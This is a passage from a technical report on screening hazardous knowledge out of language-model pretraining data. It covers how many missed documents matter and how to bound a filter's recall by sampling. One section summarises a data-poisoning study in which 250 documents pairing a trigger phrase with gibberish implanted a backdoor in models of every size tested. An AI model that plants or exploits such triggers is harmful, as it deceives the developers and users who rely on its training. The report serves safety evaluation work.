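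It isn't clear how far this applies to dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, from propensities such as toxicity, which don't require precise facts. They suspect that filtering works well for knowledge and poorly for propensities, and cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. Generating unsafe images probably involves both knowledge and propensities.

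### Evidence that the number matters

Deliberate sabotage gives the opposite result. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

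If dangerous knowledge worked the same way, dilution would offer no protection. Keeping misses below 250 would require recall above 99.93% in the invented corpus and above 99.993% in one ten times as large. Shilov and colleagues likewise argue from the poisoning result that larger models will need increasingly accurate classifiers.

Ordinary knowledge probably behaves differently. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no clean document trains the model to continue it in another way. All 250 documents also train the model on the same simple association, whereas missed target documents would cover many subjects and most would overlap only in part. Helping with a difficult laboratory procedure also takes more than one association. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

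But even a small number of misses could matter. A model that has learned ordinary biology may need very little extra text to fill in a missing step, whereas a model learning to produce gibberish after a trigger has no related knowledge to build on. The misses may also include many copies of the same page. If the filter overlooks a page that appears 250 times, the training data will be quite similar to those in the poisoning experiment. This is a reason to look for duplicates among the misses even when their total number seems acceptable.

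### Filters that leak by a known amount

A few experiments vary the quality of the filter. In one, the bilingual models of Shilov and colleagues learned Spanish quickly once a little of it got past the filter. But Spanish was far more common in their data than dangerous text is on the web. Their figures imply about 720 million Spanish tokens in a training set of 1.2 billion. A filter with 99% recall would leave about 7 million, or 1.5% of the kept text. In the invented corpus, 95% recall gives an elusion of 0.005%, about 300 times lower. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that 99% recall is too low for a rare target.

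Rathi and Radford started from a token classifier that disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens and reversed some of its decisions at random. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and each further increase mattered less. The reversals also hid harmless tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of misses. Its curve still has the same general shape as the one for unsafe images, in that effectiveness falls fastest when the filter is nearly perfect.

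Repetition in the corpus could explain that shape. Suppose that a filter misses each target document independently of the others. The chance that at least one document containing a particular fact survives then depends on how many documents contain it:

| Documents containing the fact | 95% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

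A filter with 95% recall will almost certainly miss some copies of a widely repeated fact, but it will probably remove every copy of an obscure one. A model may or may not learn a fact from a single surviving document.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent. A classifier may overlook most forum posts, or most documents in one language, and then even obscure facts in those documents survive. The protein models show the reverse case, where a filter removes one area completely and leaves the rest. At 650 million parameters, the filter for human-infecting viruses raised the model's error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with 0.161 for the broadest filter. That is over 60% of the effect with 1/42 as many removals. One family, the retroviruses, probably explains much of this, because the unfiltered models predicted it best and so their error on it had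 the most room to rise. Maiwald and colleagues found that the effect stayed mostly within the families they had removed. If text behaves similarly, a filter with 95% recall that misses one subject entirely could leave the model fully competent in that subject.

One way developers can reduce the damage from misses without building a better classifier is to lower the score threshold. Rathi and Radford did this, in some runs until the filter hid half of all tokens. Lowering the threshold suppressed medical ability more strongly, and larger models could still learn the permitted subjects from what was left, though with some loss of performance.

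The other way is to change how the model trains. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for target material. *Gradient Routing* had introduced this approach for partly labelled data. Text labelled as target material updates only the reserved part, and the developer sets that part's weights to zero after training. Unlabelled target text also updated mostly the reserved part, so zeroing it removed much of what the model had learned from that text too. When Spanish was the target and 144 million Spanish tokens were left unlabelled, the model after zeroing predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many.

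This would make a much higher miss rate tolerable if it worked at full scale, but the researchers have measured the leakage only in models of up to 64 million parameters. The method also requires the developer to deliberately train on the dangerous text, and in the Wikipedia test it slowed learning of other subjects by about 5%.

### Weak and strong filters on biothreat questions

The experiment closest to a real biosecurity filter provides less evidence about misses than it might seem to. O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter removed everything their blocklist flagged. In the second training stage, the weak filter removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejected. A lower score on the biothreat questions means the model knows less.

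| Filter | All four options shown | Each answer scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% |

The weak filter looks slightly better than the strong one on one test and slightly worse on the other, which is probably more reliable because it leaves less room for guessing. But both filters used the same blocklist in the first stage, so both models trained on whatever it missed. The comparison shows that letting some flagged documents back in did little measurable harm, but not how much harm the unflagged ones did.

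O'Brien and colleagues also released a model whose training data went through a much weaker filter, which removed 0.94% of first-stage documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed. Comparing that model with the others on the same questions would better test how much leftover text matters.

Fine-tuning experiments also give a rough sense of how many misses matter. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, which came from using the 24,453 on-topic papers twice. This suggests that 20,000 scattered misses might not be enough to restore the knowledge. Yet the filtered models of Glarou and Jaggi caught up on predicting medical papers after training on the equivalent of only about 100 documents of 1,000 tokens. Predicting a paper's wording is easier to relearn than answering questions about specific facts, which may explain some of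 the gap. Neither figure can serve as a limit on misses, because fine-tuning concentrates the text, whereas pretraining scatters it among billions of other tokens.

### Setting a limit without a known threshold

No published experiment has trained a language model on a realistic corpus with a known number of dangerous documents left in and measured what it learned from them. Glarou and Jaggi did not systematically vary the quality of their classifier, and they list sensitivity to missed subjects as unresolved. A safety case therefore has no experimental basis for allowing a particular number of misses, whether 50 or 5,000.

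A developer could get some evidence about how many misses are tolerable by returning known fractions of the removed target documents to the kept data, say 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and training a small model on each resulting dataset. If the models' dangerous knowledge rose steadily from the smallest fraction, there would be no safe allowance to certify. If it stayed flat up to 1%, the developer would have a tentative limit, as long as the test questions could detect a small rise.

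The returned documents would all be ones the filter had caught, and they might teach a model more or less than the kinds it misses. Testing on small models could also set the limit too high. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few samples that slip through, and their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. Friedrich and colleagues saw no such trend when they tripled the size of their image generator. Training on 1.2% unsafe images instead of none made a difference of 4.0 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. Nobody has run the equivalent test for hazardous text.

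## Estimating recall from random samples

Any limit on the number of harmful documents a filter missed, whether 50 or 20,000, is a claim about the documents it kept. To check that limit, an evaluator has to label some of the kept documents, and nearly all of them will be harmless. Measuring recall therefore takes a lot of labeling, which is why people keep looking for ways to avoid sampling the kept documents.

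### Why labels from the removed pile are not enough

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that it is unavoidable. The paper studies searches that select items for later review, where any relevant item the search misses is lost. The same mathematics applies to a data filter, with the removed data in place of the selected items.

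The proof compares two possible states of the same corpus. The removed pile is identical in both, but the kept pile contains no target material in the first state and consists entirely of it in the second. An evaluator who labels only removed documents will see the same labels either way, and so will report the same upper limit on the number of misses. To be right at least 95% of the time whatever the truth is, the evaluator's method must be right that often in the second state, where every kept document is a miss. It must therefore report a limit as high as the number of kept documents at least 95% of the time in both states. In the invented corpus, perfect labels for all 4 million removed documents would show only that there are at most 396 million misses.

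Ruling out even the implausible case that all 396 million kept documents are dangerous requires either labeling some of them or making an assumption about them, for example that the filter misses the same share of dangerous forum posts as of dangerous scientific papers. A certificate that relies on such an assumption is no more reliable than the assumption itself.

### Three ways to estimate recall

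The simplest design is to draw documents at random from the whole corpus before looking at what the filter did with them. The evaluator labels them all, sets aside the target documents, and counts how many of those the filter removed:

estimated recall = sampled target documents that the filter removed / all sampled target documents

The target documents in the sample are a random sample of all target documents, so this is an ordinary estimate of a proportion. In the invented corpus, 100,000 random documents would contain about 100 target documents, of which the filter would have removed about 95. The labels don't depend on the filter, so a developer can reuse them to compare several filters. (Labels that helped to choose a filter can't also certify it.)

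Alternatively, the evaluator can sample the two piles separately. Let N1 and N0 be the sizes of the removed and kept piles, n1 and n0 the numbers of documents sampled from them, and r1 and r0 the numbers of target documents found in the samples. Scaling each sample up to its pile gives estimates of the target documents removed (R1) and missed (R0):

R1 = N1 × r1 / n1

R0 = N0 × r0 / n0

estimated recall = R1 / (R1 + R0)

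Suppose the evaluator labels 10,000 removed documents and finds 950 target documents, then labels 396,000 kept documents and finds 20. Scaled up to the full piles, that gives an estimated 380,000 target documents removed and 20,000 missed, so estimated recall is 95%. This design lets the evaluator choose how many documents to label in each pile. The removed pile needs few labels because almost one in ten of its documents is target material.

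The third design is a shortcut. The evaluator samples only the kept pile, as in what e-discovery practitioners call an elusion test, and gets the rest of the calculation from somewhere else. There are two common versions:

estimated recall = C / (C + R0)

estimated recall = 1 − R0 / T

In the first, C is the number of documents the search has already counted as relevant, and the evaluator assumes that count is correct. In the second, T is a total for the whole collection that is either assumed or estimated earlier from a separate sample.

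Assuming the count is correct is easiest to defend in a lawsuit, where people have usually read each document they count as relevant. It would be a serious mistake for a training-data filter. The filter in the invented corpus removes 4 million documents, and counting all of them as target material would give a recall of 4,000,000 / 4,020,000 = 99.5%. The same method would give a recall of 95.2% for the filter that catches only half of the target material.

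Assuming a total can distort the recall estimate as much. If a developer assumed that the corpus held a million target documents instead of 400,000, then with 20,000 misses they would calculate recall as 98%. Estimating the total from a small pilot sample isn't much safer. A pilot of 10,000 random documents would contain about 10 target documents, and a count of 10 is compatible with any total from about 190,000 to 740,000. With 20,000 misses, recall could then be anywhere from 90% to 97%, even if the number of misses were known exactly.

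*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, shows that the recall implied by an elusion sample depends on how many relevant documents the search has already found. In its example, a reviewer samples 383 documents from an unread pile of 100,000 and finds 5 relevant ones, which suggests that the pile holds between 400 and 3,000. If the search had already found 30,000 relevant documents, recall is between 91% and 99%. If it had found only 4,000, recall is between 57% and 91%.

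### The shortcut in a real lawsuit

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the elusion shortcut and a fuller sampling design gave very different recall estimates for the same search. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents from Irish litigation over the collapse of a large insurer, looking for material in ten broad categories. They did this once with a tool developed by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who co-wrote the study, and once with a leading commercial tool.

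The commercial supplier recommended an elusion test, in which the reviewers sampled documents they had not read, estimated how many relevant ones remained, and compared this estimate with the number they had already marked relevant. The researchers had a second team label the same samples. For six categories, the researchers also used a broader design they call a confusion test. It samples documents the reviewers had accepted, documents they had rejected, and documents neither search had reached. An independent reviewer then labels the samples without knowing the earlier decisions.

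The table gives the commercial tool's recall under each method. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a companion paper by the same researchers (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues), gives somewhat different results for the confusion test, shown in the last column.

| Category | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, other reviewers | Confusion test | Confusion test, companion paper |
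|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

The original reviewers' elusion test gave a higher recall than the confusion test in five of the six categories. In category 4, the elusion test gave 40% and the confusion test gave 54%.

One reason for the gap is that the elusion test never looks at documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates how much this can matter with a hypothetical collection of 5 million documents:

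| | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the bottom row and the 250,000 accepted documents, so it gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000 = 76%. Using all three samples gives a recall of 225,000 / 605,000 = 37%. The article also describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test found no relevant documents and so reported 100% recall. A blind review of a random sample from the full collection estimated recall at 64%.

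Reviewers who know they are checking a discard pile also have a reason to find nothing in it, and Harbison and colleagues think they apply stricter criteria than they did during the search. That can't be the whole explanation, since the second team often reported an even higher recall than the first. The swing from 91% to 40% in category 9, on the same sample, probably has more to do with how few relevant documents the sample contained, because a few changed labels can then move the estimate a long way. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, another 2024 paper from Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, treats recall estimates as valid only when the labels are independent of the process they are meant to check.

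The size of the overstatement is less certain than its direction. In category 3 it is 20 points in one paper and 1 point in the other, and neither paper explains the difference. O'Halloran and colleagues' printed formula for the confusion test adds up relevant documents from the samples and shows no scaling of each sample to the size of its group. Without scaling, the result would not be an estimate of recall. Two of the authors were also testing their own tool against a competitor's.

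A training-data filter with several stages can go wrong in the same way, although it usually has no human reviewers to reject documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, documents flagged by a blocklist went to a classifier. A sample of only the documents that never reached the classifier would omit every target document that the classifier wrongly approved. This is another reason to sample from the final training mixture.

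### Why the usual margin of error fails

Even with a sound design, an estimate of recall can mislead if the sample contains few misses. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it does not retrieve. True recall is therefore 25%. An evaluator samples 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the rest.

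The sample from the large pile will contain about three relevant documents, but it could easily contain one or five. Each one stands for 1,000 documents in the pile, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. In the table, the other sample is assumed to contain exactly 50 relevant documents, the average number.

| Relevant documents found in the unretrieved sample | Probability | Estimated recall |
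|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 33% |
| 3 | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 17% | 20% |
| 5 or more | 18% | 17% or less |

The high estimates are much further from the true value than the low ones, so they pull the mean estimate over many repetitions up to 31%.

The usual margin of error assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, in a symmetric bell curve around the true value. The distribution of recall estimates is lopsided, with several peaks and wide gaps between the high values. The margin is also calculated from the sample itself, so if the sample of unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, the formula treats the number of misses as known to be zero and gives 100% recall with no margin of error. Webber found that intervals based on the normal distribution often contain the true recall less frequently than they should. Adding one or two to each count before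 the calculation helped in some cases but not reliably.

He also points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to use a smaller sample if they report only the estimate, because a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a missed document.

The method he recommends starts with a standard prior for each pile, which is a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents before anyone has looked. It then updates each prior with the sample from that pile, which gives a beta-binomial distribution. A computer repeatedly draws a possible count for each pile, calculates recall for each pair of counts, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the earlier example, with 950 target documents in 10,000 removed and 20 in 396,000 kept, the interval runs from about 92.5% to 97%.

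These intervals are a good summary of the evidence a sample gives about recall. In Webber's simulations, they contained the true value about as often as intended, averaged over a range of plausible collections. A certificate needs a stricter guarantee that holds at the stated confidence for the particular corpus being filtered, even if that corpus is unlike the average. Only the lower end of the interval matters for this purpose.

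### Exact bounds

The exact Clopper–Pearson bound provides that guarantee. Suppose an evaluator labels n0 kept documents and finds r0 misses. For any assumed prevalence of target material in the kept pile, the binomial distribution gives the probability of finding r0 or fewer misses. This probability falls as the assumed prevalence rises, and the upper bound is the highest prevalence at which it is still at least 5%. The lower bound is the lowest prevalence at which the probability of finding r0 or more misses is at least 5%.

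If the sample contains no misses, the formula is short. With an error probability of δ, the upper bound on prevalence is

1 − δ^(1/n0), which is roughly ln(1/δ) / n0

At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3 divided by the sample size. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The binomial calculation assumes independent draws, as if the evaluator could pick the same document twice. For sampling without replacement from a finite pile, the correct distribution is the hypergeometric, which bounds the number of misses directly. The difference is usually tiny. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, an evaluator labels 300 of 70,000 excluded sentences and finds none relevant. At 97.5% confidence, the binomial bound is 856 missed sentences and the hypergeometric bound is 853. An "exact" bound is one that is wrong no more often than its stated confidence level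 allows. It is often wrong less frequently than that, which makes it somewhat pessimistic.

For a whole-corpus sample, the evaluator applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the share of sampled target documents that the filter removed. Separate samples need one more step, because there are two unknown quantities and either bound could fail. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the permitted error between them. They take a lower bound L1 on the number of target documents removed, with error probability δ1, and an upper bound U0 on the number missed, with error probability δ0. Then

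recall is at least L1 / (L1 + U0)

with confidence of at least 1 − δ1 − δ0.

For the samples above, splitting a 5% error equally gives at least 357,300 target documents in the removed pile and at most 30,900 in the kept pile, so the lower bound on recall is 357,300 / 388,200 = 92.0%. The kept pile is the main source of uncertainty, so it makes sense to give it more of the error. With 4.5% for the kept pile and 0.5% for the removed pile, the bound rises to 92.3%. If the evaluator knew the exact number of target documents in the removed pile, the bound would rise only to 92.9%. With an equal split, labelling 2,000 removed documents instead of 10,000 would lower the bound to 91.4%. Almost all of the gap between the estimate of 95% and the bound comes from having found only 20 misses.

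These guarantees hold only if the developer fixes the filter, and the evaluator fixes the sampling plan and the error split, before anyone looks at the labels. If the developer improves the filter after reading the misses, the evaluator generally needs fresh labels to certify the new version, because repeated testing on the same labels makes success by luck more likely. The calculations also assume that every label is correct, which is a strong assumption when a single miss in 20,000 documents affects the result.

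### What the labels cost

How many documents does an evaluator need? A common survey formula gives the number of observations for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2, or 385 after rounding up

The 385 documents must all be harmful ones, since harmless documents don't help estimate recall. If 1 in 1,000 documents is harmful, finding 385 requires reviewing about 385,000 random documents. O'Halloran and colleagues estimate that an average reviewer gets through about 300 documents a day, so one person would need almost 1,300 working days.

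The formula assumes the worst case, a recall near 50%. When recall is near 95%, the same sample gives a more precise estimate. If the filter had removed 366 of the 385 target documents, the exact lower bound would be just under 93%. A much smaller sample is enough if the filter caught every target document in it. With no misses among 59 sampled target documents, the evaluator can certify 95% recall at 95% confidence. With no misses among 299, the evaluator can certify 99% recall at the same confidence. Finding that many target documents would take about 59,000 and 299,000 random documents, respectively.

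Sampling only the kept pile leads to a similar number. The ACEDS article on sample sizes starts from the target recall and works back to the number of misses it permits. If the filter removed 380,000 target documents and must have a recall of 95%, the limit is 380,000 / 0.95 − 380,000 = 20,000 misses. By the rule of three, an evaluator who finds no misses can rule out 20,000 or more with a sample of

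2.996 × 396,000,000 / 20,000 ≈ 59,300 kept documents

To turn this into a statement about recall, the evaluator also needs a lower bound on the number of target documents removed. Computing that bound requires a few thousand more labels and uses part of the permitted error.

The two designs need about the same number of labels here because the kept pile is 99% of the corpus, so only 1% of the labels in a whole-corpus sample go to removed documents. If a filter removed half of the corpus, sampling only the kept pile would halve the number of labels needed to rule out a given number of misses.

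Stricter limits quickly become impractical for human readers:

| Misses to rule out | Kept documents to label, if none is a miss | Working days for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 or more | 59,300 | 200 |
| 5,000 or more | 237,000 | 790 |
| 1,000 or more | 1.2 million | 3,900 |
| 250 or more | 4.7 million | 15,700 |

The last row sets the limit at 250 documents, the number used in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments. One person working 250 days a year would need more than 60 years to check that limit with a simple random sample.

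Sample sizes borrowed from litigation are far too small for estimating a filter's recall. O'Halloran and colleagues describe 2,395 documents as a typical elusion sample. In the invented corpus, a sample of that size with no misses would show only that the filter missed fewer than about 495,000 target documents, and that upper bound is larger than the total number of target documents in the corpus.

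### Good filters often fail

The 59,300-document test rarely passes a bad filter. If there are 20,000 misses, the sample will contain three on average, and the chance of finding none is 5%. But the test often fails good filters too. A filter with a true recall of 99% leaves 4,000 misses, and the expected number in the sample is

59,300 × 4,000 / 396,000,000 = 0.6

The chance of finding none is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, so a developer whose filter is comfortably better than required would fail almost half the time. The chance of passing is 30% at a true recall of 98% and reaches 94% only at 99.9%.

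The remedy is to take a larger sample and allow a few misses in it. Under each plan below, a filter with 20,000 misses has a 5% chance of passing.

| Misses allowed in the sample | Kept documents to label | Chance that a filter with 99% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,300 | 55% |
| 1 | 93,900 | 75% |
| 2 | 124,700 | 87% |
| 3 | 153,500 | 93% |

Doubling the number of labels raises the chance of passing from 55% to about 87%, which is probably worth the money if failure would delay a training run. The evaluator has to choose the plan in advance, because switching from the first to the second after finding a miss would give a bad filter two chances to pass and raise its overall chance above 5%.

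Failing the test is weak evidence against the filter. If the evaluator sampled the planned 59,300 documents and found one miss, the upper bound on total misses would be about 31,700, and the developer could still publish a certificate for the lower recall this implies. Reporting the bound gives more information than reporting only a pass or a fail.

### No audit can do much better

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a cleverer procedure can reduce this reading only by a limited amount, even if the evaluator chooses each document based on the labels so far or uses the classifier's scores to decide where to look.

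Let m be the number of misses that the audit is supposed to rule out. The theorem makes two demands of the audit. When there are m or more misses, it may wrongly certify that there are fewer with a probability of at most δ. When there are no misses, it must grant the certificate with a probability of at least 1 − β, since an audit that never passed anyone would be useless. Any audit that meets both demands must, when there are no misses, label on average at least

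(1 − β − δ) × N0 / m

documents from the kept pile. This holds even if the evaluator also labels the entire removed pile.

The proof compares a kept pile that contains no target material with the same pile after m target documents have been hidden in it at random. If the auditor reads T kept documents, the chance of finding any hidden ones is at most T × m / N0. An auditor who finds none sees exactly what the clean pile would have shown, and so makes the same decision, which is usually to grant the certificate. This mistake is rare only if T is large enough that the auditor is likely to find a hidden document.

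In the invented corpus, N0 / m is 396,000,000 / 20,000 = 19,800. Any audit that has 95% confidence and always passes a perfect filter must read at least 0.95 × 19,800 = 18,810 kept documents on average. The simple random sample requires 59,300, so no such audit can cut the reading by more than a factor of about three. To reduce the reading further, an evaluator has to assume something about where the misses are, such as that hardly any of them have very low classifier scores.

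The number of labels needed also depends on whether the safety case limits the number of misses or their share of the kept pile. In a corpus ten times as large, with a kept pile of 3.96 billion documents, ruling out 20,000 misses takes about 593,000 labels instead of 59,300. If the safety case instead limits elusion to 1 in 19,800, the permitted number of misses grows with the corpus, and 59,300 labels are still enough.

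## Cutting the cost of sampling when harmful documents are rare

An evaluator using a simple random sample of the documents the filter kept would have to label about 1.9 million of them to estimate the invented corpus's 20,000 misses to within 20% at 95% confidence. Several methods need fewer labels because they use extra information about where the misses might be, such as classifier scores or a second detector's findings. Some of these methods still work when that information is poor, but others give a wrong estimate with no sign that anything is wrong.

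### Stratified sampling by classifier score

Kept documents that scored just below the filter's threshold are more likely to be target material than documents that scored near zero. In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts the kept pile into groups called strata, for example by score, and draws a random sample from each. The estimate scales each sample up to the size of its stratum and adds the results:

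estimated misses = sum over all strata of (N × r / n)

Here N is the number of documents in the stratum, n is the number the evaluator labels, and r is the number of those that are target material. If p is the prevalence in a stratum, the estimate is most precise when the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to

N × √(p × (1 − p))

Large strata therefore get more labels, and so do strata where target and harmless documents are more evenly mixed.

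Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose this method for a legal duty that resembles a recall certificate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, which they argue should mean precision and recall. They tested the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. A filter based on ten keywords caught only 33% of the toxic comments. To estimate how many it missed, they divided the remaining comments into strata by the scores of a separate classifier, labelled a small pilot sample in each stratum to get a rough value of p, and allocated the other labels accordingly. The best settings saved up to half the labels that simple random sampling needed, and the worst saved none. On six Reddit forums, using a classifier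 trained on a different forum, they calculated savings of 15% to 42%.

A bad classifier can't bias this estimate, because its scores only determine which stratum a document belongs to, and people label a random sample from every stratum. But it can waste labels. If the scores were no better than chance and the evaluator still used half of the labels on the top-scoring 1%, the audit would need almost twice as many labels as a simple random sample.

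When target material is very rare, a small pilot may miss it entirely. On Reddit data, Wei and colleagues used eight strata of equal size and 50 pilot labels in each. In the invented corpus, even if every miss were in the top eighth of the kept pile, only about 1 document in 2,500 there would be target material, so 50 labels would almost certainly find none. The top stratum would have to be much narrower, or the pilot much larger. Leaving pilot labels out of the final count is also safest, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that choosing sample sizes after seeing labels can invalidate an exact bound.

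Stratifying by score also requires a score for every kept document. *Deep Ignorance* did not run its classifier on about 92% of the documents, so an evaluator would have to score those separately or group them by another feature, such as document type.

Suppose the evaluator of the invented corpus has good scores, and the top-scoring 1% of the kept pile holds 18,000 of the 20,000 misses. The best allocation of 100,000 labels is then:

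| Stratum | Documents | Misses | Prevalence | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring 1% | 3.96 million | 18,000 | 1 in 220 | 23,000 |
| The rest | 392 million | 2,000 | 1 in 196,000 | 77,000 |

The estimated number of misses has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of about 3,600. A simple random sample of the same size would have a standard error of 8,900, and would need about 600,000 labels to match the stratified design. The reduction in labels depends on how well the scores concentrate the misses. If the top 1% held only half of them, stratifying would require about 40% fewer labels, close to the best result on Reddit.

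### Why the guarantee hardly improves

Suppose the audit finds 105 target documents in the top 1%, about the expected number, and none in the rest, which happens about two times in three. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's exact bound for stratified samples divides the permitted error between the strata and adds up their separate upper bounds. Splitting a 5% error equally gives at most 21,900 misses in the top 1% and 18,800 in the rest, or 40,700 in total. A simple random sample of 100,000 documents that contains five misses gives an upper bound of 41,600. Stratifying therefore lowers the bound by about 2%, even though it cuts the standard error by more than half.

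Almost half of the stratified bound comes from documents among which the evaluator found no misses. To rule out 10,000 or more misses there, the evaluator must label about 117,000 of those documents (2.996 × 392,000,000 / 10,000) and find no misses. Sampling the top 1% more thoroughly doesn't reduce this number.

Even assuming that prevalence never rises as the score falls doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. The evaluator could then sample only the highest-scoring of the 392 million documents and apply the result to all of them. But they would still have to show that fewer than 1 in 39,200 documents in that group are target material, which takes the same 117,000 clean labels, and a miss is most likely to turn up in that group.

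Classifier scores improve estimates of recall because low-scoring documents usually include few harmful ones that the filter missed. They improve guarantees less, because a guarantee has to hold even if the filter missed many harmful documents with low scores, as could happen if the classifier doesn't recognise harmful material in some language.

Hochberg, Scovel and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility*, where they estimated how many of the 45,820 documents in an electronic edition of the US *Federal Register* were real documents rather than title pages, indexes and the like. A short script sorted the documents into apparently real and apparently not. For a sample of 200 documents, using these two groups as strata narrowed the 95% interval from over 3,100 documents to under 1,000. All 185 documents they read from the apparently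 real group were real, which surprised them because they knew the script made mistakes. By an exact bound, that group of 42,376 could still contain about 680 mistakes.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each document its own chance of selection. If each of n draws has probability q of picking a particular document, and that document turns out to be target material, it counts as

1 / (n × q)

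misses. Dividing by q cancels out the preference for high-scoring documents, so the estimate is right on average as long as every possible miss has some chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, prove that such estimates approach the true value as the sample grows, provided the weights don't become too extreme.

The best sampling probabilities depend on things the evaluator doesn't yet know. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that one formula for them contains the metric the evaluator is trying to estimate. Marchant and Rubinstein start from classifier scores and revise the probabilities after each batch of labels. In tests with 2,000 labels per dataset, their method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on six of seven datasets. The gains were largest where one class was rare. But their confidence regions rely on a large-sample approximation, so they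 don't give the guarantee a certificate needs.

An evaluator can rely too heavily on the scores. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) derives selection probabilities proportional to the square root of the score rather than the score itself. In the invented corpus, prevalence in the top 1% is about 890 times the prevalence in the rest, but the best allocation samples documents in the top 1% at about 30 times the rate of the others. Sampling them at 890 times the rate would bring the standard error for 100,000 labels back to 8,900, the same as sampling without scores.

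Sampling the highest-scoring documents even more heavily can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the evaluator can label 20,000 documents and draws 19,000 of them from the top 1%. Each of the other 1,000 then represents 392,000 documents. In about 199 audits out of 200, none of those 1,000 is target material, and the evaluator estimates about 18,000 misses and 95.5% recall. In the remaining audit, one of them is target material, which adds 392,000 misses to the estimate and lowers the estimated recall to 48%. The estimated number of misses still averages out to the correct 20,000 over many audits. But if the low-scoring documents held 20,000 misses instead of 2,000, the evaluator would still find none of them in about 95% of audits and would report 95.5% recall.

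Pinterest uses importance sampling every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which weights each item by its number of views and a risk score. Adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

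In a simulation with 10,000 labels, where 0.5% of items were violations, using the score to weight the draws narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the draws further on high-scoring items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. Making the score progressively worse at telling violations from other items had a smaller effect, widening the interval by 27% and then by 63%, without noticeable bias.

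The evaluator can limit the weights by making some of the draws uniformly at random, which *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* recommends as a defence against inaccurate scores. If half of the 20,000 draws were uniform, no hit could count as more than 39,600 misses. Survey statisticians also rescale the weights to match the sample they drew. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) explains that this often reduces the error but can add bias if the rarely selected units are unusual. Rescaling wouldn't help with the hit that counts as 392,000 documents, which can occur even when the sample contains exactly the planned number of low-scoring documents.

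### Two-stage labelling

A language model can read far more documents than experts can. At Pinterest, a language model labels the whole sample and people check a random part of it. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs about 95% less per thousand labels than human review. But when only 1 in 19,800 of the documents a filter keeps is harmful, even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than harmful documents the filter missed, so experts have to check everything the model flags.

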